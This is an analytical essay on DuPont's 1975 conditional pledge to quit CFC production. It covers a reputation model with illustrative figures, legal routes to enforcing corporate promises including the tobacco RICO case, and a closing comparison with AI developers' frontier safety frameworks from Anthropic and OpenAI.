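There is little direct evidence that the pledge influenced DuPont's decision. DuPont officials denied that the senators' letter had affected them. Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from company officials, describe arguments about science, regulators, customers and rivals, but do not report anyone mentioning the 1975 promise in 1988. This is only weak evidence against the pledge's influence, because they were studying DuPont's business strategy and managers seldom volunteer that embarrassment moved them.

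Malloy, the vice-president for external affairs, reportedly told his colleagues that if DuPont did nothing, other producers would publicly leave the CFC business. He wanted DuPont to announce its exit first and get most of the credit. It may be true that nobody discussed finances that week, but at least one senior executive discussed what the company stood to gain.

Malloy wanted praise for leading the industry, which DuPont could have earned without ever making a promise. The EPA gave the company an award in 1990 for protecting the ozone layer, and in 2002 DuPont received the National Medal of Technology for its leadership on CFCs.

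The pledge may have had a narrower effect. The panel's report made Heckert's letter look badly out of date within 11 days, and Baucus was about to hold hearings. If the senators had never written, DuPont could have spent months studying the report. Instead, it might have to explain publicly why the condition it had just reaffirmed was still not met. This could have hurried the announcement. It could also have encouraged DuPont to promise a complete end to production, as it had in 1975, rather than just a deeper cut.

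Thomas called for a complete phase-out six months after DuPont's announcement, and the treaty's members agreed to one 27 months after it. If DuPont would otherwise have waited for one of these events, the pledge brought its decision forward by between six months and a little over two years. The true figure is probably lower, because DuPont's own scientists were recommending the change and Malloy thought rivals were about to act. A few weeks or months seems the best guess, and zero is quite possible. There is no sign that the pledge reduced DuPont's production at all between 1976 and 1987.

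### When reputation can hold a company to its word

Why would a promise that had so little effect for 12 years have any in 1988? A simple model of reputation gives a possible answer. A company that cares only about profit keeps a pledge when

L < p × C

Here L is the net profit the company loses by keeping the pledge, p is the chance that outsiders catch it breaking the pledge, and C is what it would lose if caught.

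L is a net figure because a company that stops selling one product may sell another in its place. C covers lost customers, harsher laws and officials who no longer believe what the company tells them. C should include only the extra damage caused by having promised, because selling something dangerous can hurt a company's reputation even if it never promised anything.

A company that breaks a conditional pledge is usually less likely to be caught than it seems, because outsiders have to establish that the condition has been met, notice that the company has not acted, and get customers or legislators to care. If each step has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all three is one in eight. DuPont's vague wording made it especially hard to establish that the condition had been met.

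An episode from the 1980s suggests how much being caught hurt DuPont. After the lower forecasts came out, its representatives told scientists and officials that the CFC market was "mature" and would not grow much. When the atmospheric chemist Ralph Cicerone said in a 1984 talk that the market was growing, a DuPont manager called him irresponsible. Linden reports that Cicerone was right and output then rose by roughly 7 percent a year. In March 1986, EPA officials confronted the industry with three independent studies that forecast growth.

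DuPont's managers said the figures for 1980 to 1983 had looked flat. Robert Watson, the NASA scientist who later presented the ozone panel's results, had believed the company but came to think it had lied. Losing the trust of Watson, who went on to join the White House staff, hurt DuPont. But the company received its EPA award within about four years of the confrontation, so the damage to its public standing did not last long.

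### A worked example for 1975, 1980 and 1988

No one outside DuPont knows the real values of L, p and C, so the figures below are illustrative. They show only how the same promise could be worth breaking at one time and keeping at another. All amounts are per year, in 1988 dollars.

DuPont sold about $600 million of CFCs in 1988. The example uses that figure for 1975 and 1980 as well, because the company's output was about the same in 1977 and 1990 and prices had barely changed after inflation. The assumed profit is 10 percent of sales in 1975 and 1988, and 5 percent in 1980, when the business was weak.

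DuPont's total revenue in 1988 was roughly $30 billion, so CFCs brought in about 2 percent of it. If being caught would cost 0.2 percent of total revenue, the loss would be $60 million a year. DuPont was smaller in 1975 and 1980, so $60 million probably overstates the cost in those years.

The example assumes no profit from substitutes in 1975 and 1980, since customers could have bought cheap CFCs from DuPont's competitors. The treaty had changed this by 1988. DuPont was already going to lose half its CFC production, so keeping the pledge meant giving up only the other half, worth $300 million in sales and $30 million in profit.

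If substitutes sold for five times the price of CFCs, DuPont could earn the same revenue by replacing a fifth of the volume, or a tenth at ten times the price. If it expected to replace 30 percent of the remaining volume at five times the price, it would expect to sell $450 million of substitutes a year and earn $45 million at the same 10 percent margin. Subtracting $20 million for extra research and new plants leaves $25 million.

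| Illustrative figures, per year | 1975 | 1980 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC profit given up | $60 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Profit from substitutes, after extra costs | $0 | $0 | $25 million |
| **Net profit lost (L)** | $60 million | $30 million | $5 million |
| Chance of being caught (p) | 20% | 5% | 50% |
| Cost of being caught (C) | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| **Expected cost of breaking the pledge (p × C)** | $12 million | $3 million | $30 million |
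| Chance of being caught above which keeping it pays | None | 50% | About 8% |
| Does the pledge hold? | No | No | Yes |

In 1975, the pledge could not have bound DuPont even if the company had been certain to be caught breaking it, because CFCs earned as much as being caught would have cost. In 1980, CFCs were less profitable, and the pledge would have bound DuPont if the chance of being caught had been above 50%. But most people had lost interest in the ozone layer after the spray-can ban, and there is no sign that any official was asking DuPont to keep its promise.

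By 1988 the senators' letter and the panel's report had raised the chance that DuPont would be caught if it broke its pledge, and the treaty had made the pledge cheap to keep by limiting DuPont's competitors as well. The treaty matters more in this example because, with only $5 million at stake, even a 10 percent chance of being caught would have been enough to make DuPont keep the pledge.

For 1988, the pledge changes the result only if DuPont expected its substitutes to replace between about 13 and 33 percent of the remaining volume. Below that range, DuPont would lose more by keeping the pledge than by breaking it. Above it, DuPont would earn more by quitting even if it had promised nothing. DuPont hoped to meet up to 40 percent of future CFC demand with HCFCs alone, which would put it above the range, but a failed toxicity test could have left it below 13 percent.

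The meaning of "stop" matters just as much. The pledge set no deadline, which is partly why DuPont could afford to keep it. If it had required DuPont to close its plants at once, the company would have lost the full $60 million a year for about five years, until substitutes were ready. That total is twice the expected cost of breaking its word.

The model can also be applied to the research on substitutes that DuPont suspended around 1980. Linden says the company spent $15 million on this work in the late 1970s, or about $3 million a year over five years, which roughly agrees with Doyle's figure of $3 million to $4 million a year. In the example, having substitutes to sell is worth $25 million a year. A company that spends $4 million a year to develop them expects to gain if it sees more than a 16 percent chance that a promise or a law will force it to stop making CFCs. DuPont acted as if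 the chance was lower when it suspended the work.

Falkner puts the spending much higher, at about $70 million in the second half of the 1970s, though he may be counting more kinds of work. At that rate, $14 million a year, the break-even chance would be 56 percent, and suspending the research would be easier to defend. Whichever figure is right, the suspension kept the pledge expensive for DuPont to honor.

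The example leaves out anything DuPont's managers did because they thought it was right. Some of them probably cared about the ozone layer. But DuPont kept making CFCs after its own scientists' warning in 1986, when stopping would have cost it more.

### How often anyone notices a broken promise

The chance of being caught is the hardest number in the model to estimate from a single case, but corporate climate targets provide a much larger sample. In a January 2025 study in *Nature Climate Change*, researchers at the business schools of Harvard, New York University and the University of California, Berkeley examined 1,041 companies with emissions targets ending in 2020. They checked what the companies later reported to CDP, a nonprofit that collects environmental data from businesses.

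Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that the targets of 320 companies, or 31 percent of the sample, "disappeared", meaning that the company stopped reporting progress or moved the goal into the future. Another 88 companies admitted missing their targets, about 8 percent of the sample and 12 percent of the companies that reported an outcome. The remaining 633 or so, about 61 percent, reported success.

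A company can stop mentioning a target. In 2017 the Finnish airline Finnair said that by 2020 it would cut the carbon intensity of its business by about 17 percent from the 2013 level. In 2020 its financial statements did not mention this goal, and by then it had announced two more ambitious ones for 2025 and 2045.

The researchers also tried to find out whether companies were dropping targets they were going to miss. They examined 117 companies with targets for total emissions and found that 63 percent would have fallen short. "You're only getting the ones that tell you their progress," said Shirley Lu of Harvard, one of the authors. If the same share applied to all 320, about 200 companies would have failed without saying so, more than twice as many as admitted it. This estimate is rough because the other companies had different kinds of targets.

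The researchers searched two databases of business news for the 88 companies that had admitted failure and found reports of only three of the failures, or 3.4 percent. Companies whose targets had disappeared were probably even less likely to draw coverage, since they had published no failure for a reporter to find. The researchers cannot name these companies because their agreement with CDP forbids it.

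These targets should have been easier to check than DuPont's pledge because each had a number and a date, which the pledge lacked. No one needed to argue about when the targets were due, whereas reporters had no obvious year in which to follow up on DuPont's pledge.

DuPont was still probably more likely to be caught breaking its promise than most companies with climate targets. It was the largest producer of CFCs, which people had read about for years, and environmental groups and senators remembered what it had said. Most climate targets are small promises by companies that few people watch. News coverage is also an incomplete measure, because investors and customers can notice a missed target without reading about it. The 61 percent who reported success show that companies often do what they said they would, although some of the goals were modest.

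NewClimate Institute's opinion article *To make progress on climate we need to hold companies to account* argues that the current system rewards ambitious targets more than results. In the model's terms, a company gets credit when it makes the promise and risks little by dropping it later. DuPont was in much the same position in 1975.

DuPont's record with another chemical also suggests that reputation does little to restrain a company when outsiders don't know much about what it is doing. Shapira and Zingales (2026) studied DuPont's six decades of emissions of PFOA, a toxic industrial compound. They used thousands of internal documents released through lawsuits to reconstruct how executives weighed the costs and benefits of polluting, and they ask how litigation, regulation and reputation could all fail to deter a respected company at the same time. The case against CFCs, by contrast, had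 been in *Nature* since 1974, and anyone could compare it with DuPont's advertisement.

If the chance of being caught in 1988 had been 3.4 percent, as it was for the companies that missed their climate targets, breaking the pledge would have had an expected cost of about $2 million a year in the worked example. Keeping it would have cost $5 million, so DuPont would have done better to break its word, even with the treaty in place and substitutes on the way. It took a letter from three senators, which nobody was obliged to write, to make DuPont less likely to do so.

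## Whether the law can enforce such a promise

The three senators could only remind DuPont of its promise. A court might have ordered the company to keep it, but apparently no one asked a court to do so. A plaintiff would have needed a legal ground for enforcing the promise and the right to sue on that ground. A plaintiff could have tried several grounds, but the 1975 advertisement fits none of them well.

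### Contract

A contract normally needs an offer, an acceptance, and something given in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. Courts treat most advertisements as invitations to do business, not as offers. The best-known exception is the 1892 English case *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*. The company sold a device for inhaling carbolic acid fumes. It advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using the device three times a day for two weeks, and said it had put £1,000 in a bank to show its sincerity. Louisa Carlill followed the instructions, caught influenza and sued.

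The Court of Appeal made the company pay. It held that the advertisement was an offer to anyone who read it, and that Carlill had accepted by using the device as directed. The bank deposit showed that the company was serious.

John Leonard lost *Leonard v. PepsiCo*, which a federal court in New York decided in 1999. A Pepsi commercial had shown a Harrier fighter jet as a prize for 7 million promotional points. Customers could buy points for 10 cents each, so Leonard sent in about $700,000 for a plane worth about $23 million. The judge ruled that an advertisement is an offer only if it is clear and definite and leaves nothing to negotiate. She added that no reasonable person would have believed Pepsi was really offering a jet.

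DuPont was plainly more serious than PepsiCo, but its ad in The New York Times had a legal weakness, because it did not ask readers to do anything in return. Carlill, by contrast, had bought a smoke ball and inhaled from it for weeks.

DuPont wanted legislators to wait for more research, but it argued that waiting was good policy and did not offer its promise in exchange. The Supreme Court had also held since *Stone v. Mississippi* in 1880 that a legislature cannot bargain away its power to protect public health, so it is hard to treat a state's decision to wait as one side of a deal.

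If there had been a contract, a court could have filled some of the gaps in DuPont's wording. When a contract gives no date, judges usually require performance within a reasonable time. When one side decides whether a condition is met, it must decide honestly, and often reasonably. DuPont would have had to defend its reading of the Academy's 1979 forecast before a judge. Courts do refuse to enforce promises that are too vague, and "prepared to stop" is nearly that vague. The bigger problem was that DuPont had not made a bargain with anyone.

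### People who relied on the promise

Promissory estoppel is the usual basis for enforcing a promise when nobody gave anything in exchange for it. A court may enforce the promise if the person or company that made it should have expected someone to rely on it, someone did, and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice. In *Ricketts v. Scothorn*, an 1898 Nebraska case, a grandfather gave his granddaughter a written promise of $2,000 so that she would not have to work. She quit her job, and the court made his estate pay.

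Workers in Youngstown, Ohio, tried this argument against U.S. Steel in 1980, over a promise that resembled DuPont's. Managers had said that two aging mills would stay open as long as they were profitable, and the workers made concessions to help. When the company announced that it would close the mills anyway, the union sued. A federal appeals court ruled for U.S. Steel, partly because the mills had not met the condition. The union had calculated profit before subtracting some of the company's overhead, and the court accepted the company's method instead. A court would have had much less guidance in deciding when "reputable evidence" had shown a health hazard than in deciding whether the mills were profitable, which was at least a matter of accounting.

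A Michigan case shows how readily courts treat a company's public assurances as hopes rather than promises. General Motors had won tax breaks from Ypsilanti Township while talking about jobs at its Willow Run plant, then decided to move the work to Texas. A trial judge ordered the company to keep the work at Willow Run. An appeals court reversed the order in 1993, reasoning that companies seeking tax breaks naturally talk this way and that the township should not have taken it as a promise.

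DuPont's wording was closer to a promise than GM's, but it is hard to name anyone who relied on it and was worse off as a result. Customers who kept buying CFCs were unlikely to ask a judge to cut off their supply. The Consumer Product Safety Commission held back in July 1975, but it was following the federal task force's advice. People who later developed skin cancer could not have shown that they would have done anything differently if DuPont had said nothing. Even a successful plaintiff might have received only the money lost by relying on the promise, because courts can limit the remedy in these cases.

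### Deceptive advertising

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices without proving that anyone relied on them or that the company meant to deceive. Under the policy it adopted in 1983, it has to show that a statement is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. Its earlier test was, if anything, easier to meet. But private citizens cannot sue under the FTC Act, as a federal appeals court in Washington held in 1973, so only the commission could have used the act against DuPont in 1975.

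The FTC did act against an industry's claims about science in the 1970s. It ordered an egg producers' group to stop advertising that no scientific evidence linked eggs to heart disease. A federal appeals court largely upheld the order in 1977, in *National Commission on Egg Nutrition v. FTC*. The group could still argue that the evidence was weak, but it could not deny that there was any.

DuPont was more careful. It said that no experiment had shown actual ozone depletion, which was true. It could also have argued that its ad was part of a political debate, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than sales talk. The egg producers made that argument and lost, but they were discussing whether eggs were safe to eat, while DuPont was mainly discussing whether states should pass laws.

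The FTC's remedies were also poorly suited to a broken promise to stop production. The agency could have ordered DuPont to withdraw a misleading ad, or perhaps to publish a correction, as it made the maker of Listerine do for claiming the mouthwash prevented colds. It could not have closed a CFC plant just because DuPont had promised to stop production.

### What companies say about their own conduct

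DuPont's pledge was about its own future behavior, while much of the law on deception concerns products. *Kasky v. Nike* is the leading American case on whether statements about a company's own behavior count as advertising. In the 1990s Nike defended its treatment of workers in Asian factories in press releases and in letters to newspapers and universities. Marc Kasky, a California activist, claimed that some of the statements were false. He did not claim that they had harmed him, because California law then let anyone sue over false advertising on the public's behalf.

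In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled for Kasky by four votes to three. It held that a company's factual claims about its own business are commercial speech when the company makes them to likely customers to promote sales. The First Amendment therefore did not protect Nike if its claims were false or misleading. The US Supreme Court took up the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding it. Nike then settled for $1.5 million, before any court had decided whether its statements were false.

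A court applying this rule to DuPont might well have treated the ad as commercial speech, because the company had customers to reassure after Johnson Wax gave up CFC sprays. But the rule covers claims of fact. Nike was describing existing factories that an inspector could have visited, and DuPont had nothing comparable to inspect in 1975. Private suits also became harder to bring in 2004, when California voters required plaintiffs to have lost money or property.

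### Investors

Shareholders can sue over false statements under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5. They must show that a company knowingly or recklessly misled them about something important to investors, and that they lost money as a result. They must also have bought or sold shares, a requirement the Supreme Court confirmed in *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* on June 9, 1975, three weeks before DuPont's ad appeared.

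Courts often dismiss such claims as "puffery", meaning statements so general that no sensible investor would rely on them. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 after breaking the company's ethics rules, and investors argued that its published ethics code had misled them. A federal appeals court disagreed in 2017, reasoning that such codes set out aspirations and do not guarantee that everyone will follow them.

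Lawsuits over specific claims have a better chance. In 2012 a federal judge in West Virginia allowed investors to sue Massey Energy over its statements about mine safety, after an explosion had killed 29 miners. Besides saying that it cared about safety, Massey had published accident rates that the investors said were false.

DuPont's pledge falls somewhere between these cases, because it named an action but no number. An investor would also have had trouble proving a loss. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's sales, and in most years the company made more money by continuing to produce them, so shareholders stood to lose more if DuPont kept the pledge than if it broke it.

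### When a promise counts as a lie

A recurring difficulty in deception cases is that a promise about the future, unlike a statement about the past or present, is neither true nor false when someone makes it. People often break honest promises because circumstances change or they change their minds.

Courts treat a promise as a statement about the speaker's present intentions. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), the directors of an English company borrowed money from the public, saying they would use it to expand the business, when they really wanted it to pay urgent debts. The judges ruled that this was fraud. Lord Justice Bowen wrote that the state of a man's mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion."

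American courts follow the same rule, and a broken promise alone does not prove that the speaker never meant to keep it. A federal appeals court applied the rule strictly in 2016, when it threw out a penalty of more than $1.2 billion over mortgages sold by Countrywide, a lender Bank of America had bought. Countrywide had promised in its contracts to deliver good loans. The government had evidence that staff knowingly delivered bad ones, but not that anyone intended to do so when the company signed the contracts. The court said this could be a breach of contract but was not fraud.

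To show that DuPont lied in 1975, then, someone would have had to prove that it would not have stopped production even if it had accepted the evidence. The chairman's reported dismissal of the ozone theory does little to prove this. The Greenpeace paper *Du Pont* reports that in July 1975, about two weeks after the ad, a trade magazine quoted him calling the theory "a science fiction tale" and "utter nonsense". If he said this, he did not expect to have to keep the promise. But he could still have meant it, because a person can sincerely promise to act if something happens while being certain that it won't.

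As a perverse result, the more confident managers are that a danger is imaginary, the more freely they can promise to act on it without committing fraud. DuPont's later conduct would also have helped its defense. It announced a phase-out nearly 13 years after its promise and then carried it out, which is some evidence that it always meant to stop.

### Why broken privacy promises are different

Companies have had to answer for broken privacy promises much more often. Toysmart, an online toy shop, told customers it would never share their personal information. When it failed in 2000, it offered its customer list for sale, and the FTC sued. Toysmart never sold the list. A Disney subsidiary that owned most of the company paid $50,000 to have Toysmart destroy it.

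Like DuPont's pledge, Toysmart's promise was about the future, and the FTC did not have to prove that the company had planned to break it. The commission treats a privacy promise as part of what persuades customers to hand over their data, so a company that later breaks the promise has misled them, whatever it originally intended.

These cases are easier for several reasons. The company makes the promise to particular people who give something up because of it, so there is an exchange much like the one in Carlill's case. The company usually repeats the promise on its website every day, often in the present tense ("we do not share your data"), which becomes a false statement of fact on the day the sharing starts. A breach is also easier to prove, because showing that a company has sold a list doesn't require scientific evidence about the atmosphere.

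A company often pays little for a first offense, but it usually has to sign an order that can last 20 years, and breaking that order is expensive. In 2011, Facebook settled charges that it had made public some information it had told users they could keep private. The settlement included such an order, and in 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion for violating it.

The FTC could have tried the same theory against DuPont, since people who bought Freon products after 1975 had heard that the company would stop making CFCs if the evidence of harm was strong enough. The agency would first have had to prove that the evidence was strong enough, a judgment DuPont had reserved for itself. The theory is also less secure than its record suggests, because most companies settle privacy cases and judges have seldom had to decide how far it applies.

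### The cigarette makers' promise to stop

The closest parallel to DuPont's pledge comes from the tobacco industry. In 1953 the heads of five American cigarette companies met to discuss growing fears about smoking and hired a public relations firm. On January 4, 1954, they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers. They said smoking had not been proven to cause lung cancer and promised to help pay for research. *The Alleged Racketeering Acts*, a list the US government later drew up for court, describes the ad as a promise to safeguard smokers' health, support disinterested research and publish the results.

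Philip Morris went further and promised to quit the business. *A promise is a promise*, an article by the public health researcher Cummings, cites three occasions. In 1954 George Weissman, a vice-president, said the company would stop business immediately if it had "any thought or knowledge" that it was selling a harmful product. In 1972 another vice-president, James Bowling, told The Wall Street Journal that "if our product is harmful, we'll stop making it". In 1997 a lawyer in a Florida court case asked the chief executive, Geoffrey Bible, what he would do with his factories if scientists proved that cigarettes caused cancer, and Bible said he would "shut it down instantly".

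Weissman's version was much stricter than DuPont's ad. The mere thought that CFCs were harmful would have been enough evidence, harm "in any way" would have counted, and the company was to stop at once. It would have been hard to make the pledge tighter without naming an outside judge.

Philip Morris eventually conceded that the condition of its promise had been met. In October 1999 it acknowledged on its website an "overwhelming medical and scientific consensus" that smoking causes lung cancer and other diseases. A few months later, its representatives denied in a letter to securities regulators that this was an admission that cigarettes cause illness. In November 2002 the company put inserts in 28 newspapers saying that it agreed with the consensus.

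Philip Morris went on selling cigarettes. A group of health agencies in upstate New York ran ads inside buses and printed postcards that asked the company to keep its promise and stop making Marlboros. Cummings suggests that Philip Morris did little to tell smokers about its new position because it saw that the position conflicted with its promise. He was sympathetic to the campaign and offers no internal document showing that this was the company's reason, but the two did conflict. DuPont could at least argue for years about whether the evidence was good enough, but nobody could make Philip Morris stop even after it had accepted the evidence.

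### The 2006 judgment

By then the US government was suing nine cigarette makers and two trade groups. It had brought the case in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which Congress passed in 1970 with organized crime in mind. The trial lasted nine months. On August 17, 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled mostly for the government. She found that the companies had schemed to defraud smokers in "most, but not all" of the areas the government alleged (Kessler 2006, *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*).

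In *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2009), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of the ruling and summarized the cigarette companies' schemes. The companies had falsely denied that smoking and secondhand smoke cause disease, that nicotine is addictive, that they controlled nicotine levels to keep people addicted, and that they marketed to young people. They had also falsely presented "light" cigarettes as less dangerous and suppressed documents and research.

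The promise to stop selling a harmful product is not on that list. The court did consider the Frank Statement, but the most important part was its claim that the link with cancer was unproven, which the industry repeated for more than 40 years. Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005) argued that the statement's pledges to support research "were not false when made", that the companies had fulfilled them, and that nobody had designed them to defraud smokers. This is the standard defense of a promise, and it shows why a plaintiff would rather attack a denial. The government had decades of flat denials to choose from and did not need to prove what Weissman had intended in 1954.

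### What the government had to prove

The racketeering acts in the case were mail and wire fraud. The government had to show a scheme to deceive people about something important to a reasonable buyer, mailings or broadcasts that helped carry it out, and the companies' intent to defraud. RICO also required at least two such acts by each company as part of a pattern.

Intent was the hard part to prove because a company has no mind of its own. The D.C. Circuit therefore looked at the people who made or approved each statement. It doubted that a court could find a company guilty by adding together what different employees knew. But it was willing to infer intent when a company had established a fact through research and accepted it in internal memos, and a senior executive then denied it in public. It also held that reckless disregard for the truth was enough.

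The government had plenty of this kind of evidence. Joseph Cullman, the president of Philip Morris, said on television in 1971 that cigarettes did not endanger pregnant women or their babies, two years after his head of research had told him otherwise. William Farone, who worked at the company for 18 years, testified that he had never spoken with a scientist there who said smoking did not cause disease. The public relations chief of the industry's trade group warned the group's president in writing that someone might find they were "making false or misleading statements to promote the sale of cigarettes."

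The companies replied that by then everyone knew smoking was dangerous, so their denials could not have mattered. The judges rejected this argument, asking only whether a reasonable smoker would consider the subject important, not whether anyone had believed the denials.

The same reasoning suggests how a conditional pledge like Bowling's in 1972 could be fraudulent. Anyone who says "if our product is harmful, we'll stop making it" implies that he does not already think it harmful. If Bowling knew what Cullman had been told, he already thought the condition was met, and the company had no plans to stop. His promise would then have been false when he made it. Weissman's 1954 promise is harder to judge, because the case that people at Philip Morris knew cigarettes were harmful is weaker for that year than for the 1970s.

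### How DuPont differs

DuPont had no comparable secret, and its public statements were much closer to what its own experts believed. In its ad, the company said that the theory lacked direct proof, which matched the published science in 1975.

| | Philip Morris and cigarettes | DuPont and CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Promises to stop | 1954, 1972, 1997 | 1974, 1975, March 1988 |
| Its own scientists accept the danger | By the 1970s at the latest | 1986, for continued growth in CFCs |
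| The company agrees publicly | 2002 | September 1986 for growth, March 1988 for the need to end production |
| What it did next | Kept selling cigarettes | Ended ordinary US production by the end of 1995 |

In 1986 DuPont came out for a worldwide limit only three months after Steed and McFarland began their review, which doesn't suggest a cover-up. The letter of March 4, 1988, from Heckert, the chairman, is more suspicious. If McFarland had already told him what the Ozone Trends Panel was about to report, a prosecutor could have argued that Heckert had misled three senators, but nobody has shown that McFarland had told him.

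DuPont was more exposed to a charge of telling half-truths. The D.C. Circuit held that even a partly true statement can be fraud if the speaker uses it to create a false belief. DuPont's 1979 statement that no one had ever detected ozone depletion was true, but it sounded more reassuring than it was because the predicted loss was still too small to detect. But the UNEP committee had published the detection limit, which makes it difficult to prove that anyone at the company meant to deceive.

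DuPont also had a defense for much of what it said in these years. The Noerr-Pennington doctrine, which comes from the First Amendment right to petition the government, generally protects attempts to persuade legislators and officials, and DuPont's 1975 ads were largely such an attempt. The D.C. Circuit held that the doctrine does not protect deliberate misrepresentation, so DuPont would have lost this defense only if the government could prove an intent to deceive, which was missing.

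### What winning achieved

Even the tobacco judgment did not require the companies to stop selling cigarettes. Kessler ordered them to drop words such as "light" and "mild" and to publish corrections about the dangers of smoking. The government had also asked for large sums of money, but an appeals court ruled in 2005 that judges in civil RICO cases can only prevent future violations and cannot take away past profits. In the introduction to her ruling, reproduced in Clear The Air's *Findings from United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Kessler wrote that the appeals court's decision also ruled out a program to help smokers quit and fines for missing targets on youth smoking. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* called the outcome largely a moral victory.

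The case was also slow. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2016) was still dealing with remedies more than 15 years after the government sued. The corrections did not begin to run in newspapers and on television until November 2017, almost 64 years after the Frank Statement.

The same companies had meanwhile made promises that courts could enforce. In 1998 the largest of them signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, which had been suing them over the cost of treating smokers. They agreed to pay the states, to stop targeting young people in their advertising and to stop misrepresenting the health effects of smoking. In return, the states dropped their lawsuits. This was an ordinary contract in which each side gave something, and state courts could settle disputes about it.

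At the federal trial, Philip Morris USA and the other companies relied on that difference. They argued that Kessler did not need to order anything because the settlement already bound them and the states could enforce it. She rejected this argument because the companies had not fully complied and some of the terms were about to expire. Still, they had signed an agreement that the states could sue to enforce. DuPont could have signed one too. In 1975 about a dozen states were considering laws against CFC sprays, and any of them could have asked the company to put its promise into a binding agreement, with the National Academy of Sciences judging the evidence.

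## What AI developers have promised, and on what conditions

Several frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have made promises of the same form as DuPont's. They have promised to hold back a model if it shows a dangerous ability and the safeguards fall short. They publish these promises in frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a company has to strengthen its safeguards or halt.

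These frameworks are conditional pledges, and they are much longer than DuPont's, which was one sentence in an advertisement. Anthropic's current policy is 21 pages long.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, says in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that it came up with the idea for these policies in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one that September. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels and listed the protections each level required. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic's central promise was to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

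A 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* summed up the 2023 promise as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The original policy made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state whose reckless AI development was about to cause a catastrophe, but not for an ordinary competitor pulling ahead.

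OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed on May 17, 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to state the threshold at which it would consider a risk intolerable. If a company could not keep a risk below that threshold, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all." This promise is firmer than DuPont's "prepared to stop", but each company chose its own thresholds.

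Holden Karnofsky made the best-known argument for these promises in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company.) In one of his examples, a developer promises that if a model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the public will have no easy way to get that help from it, and that the developer will delay the model if necessary.

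Karnofsky's main point was that people can agree on such a promise without agreeing on when, or whether, the danger will arrive. Someone who thinks the dangerous ability is decades away gives up little by promising to act when it appears, and the same promise gives someone who expects it next year a plan. A company can also use the promise to decide which protections to start building before it needs them. DuPont's managers could have accepted their pledge for the same reason in 1975, since they doubted the condition would ever be met.

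The wording of the 2023 and 2024 promises is no longer current. The only deadline in the Seoul commitments has passed, Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have replaced their first frameworks.

### Anthropic's two sets of promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model crosses a threshold make a "strong argument" that the model will not lead to catastrophe. The company says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

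Anthropic gives a reason DuPont would have recognized. If one developer paused while others kept developing AI without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

Some of its own promises do not depend on what competitors do. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, including filters that block dangerous requests and defenses against theft of the model.

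The promises to delay a model are narrower. They apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, and only in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make the strong argument or no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make the argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

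The two commitments do not cover the case people worry about most, in which a competitor with weak safeguards is close behind. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases they do not cover, but it does not promise to delay. It would also have no duty to delay if it could not tell how good its competitors' safeguards were, and it concedes that it will often lack this information.

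Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, judge whether the evidence is good enough. If their case for going ahead rests largely on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve it too. Outside reviewers must comment publicly when a report on a highly capable model leaves out important information, but they have no veto.

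### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still applying in September 2026, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It is meant to address harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Each area has two thresholds. At High, a model would significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At Critical, a model could create a new kind of danger, so safeguards must also be in place during development. OpenAI had not worked out the safeguards for Critical when it wrote the framework, and it promised to "halt further development" until it had.

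OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees the decision.

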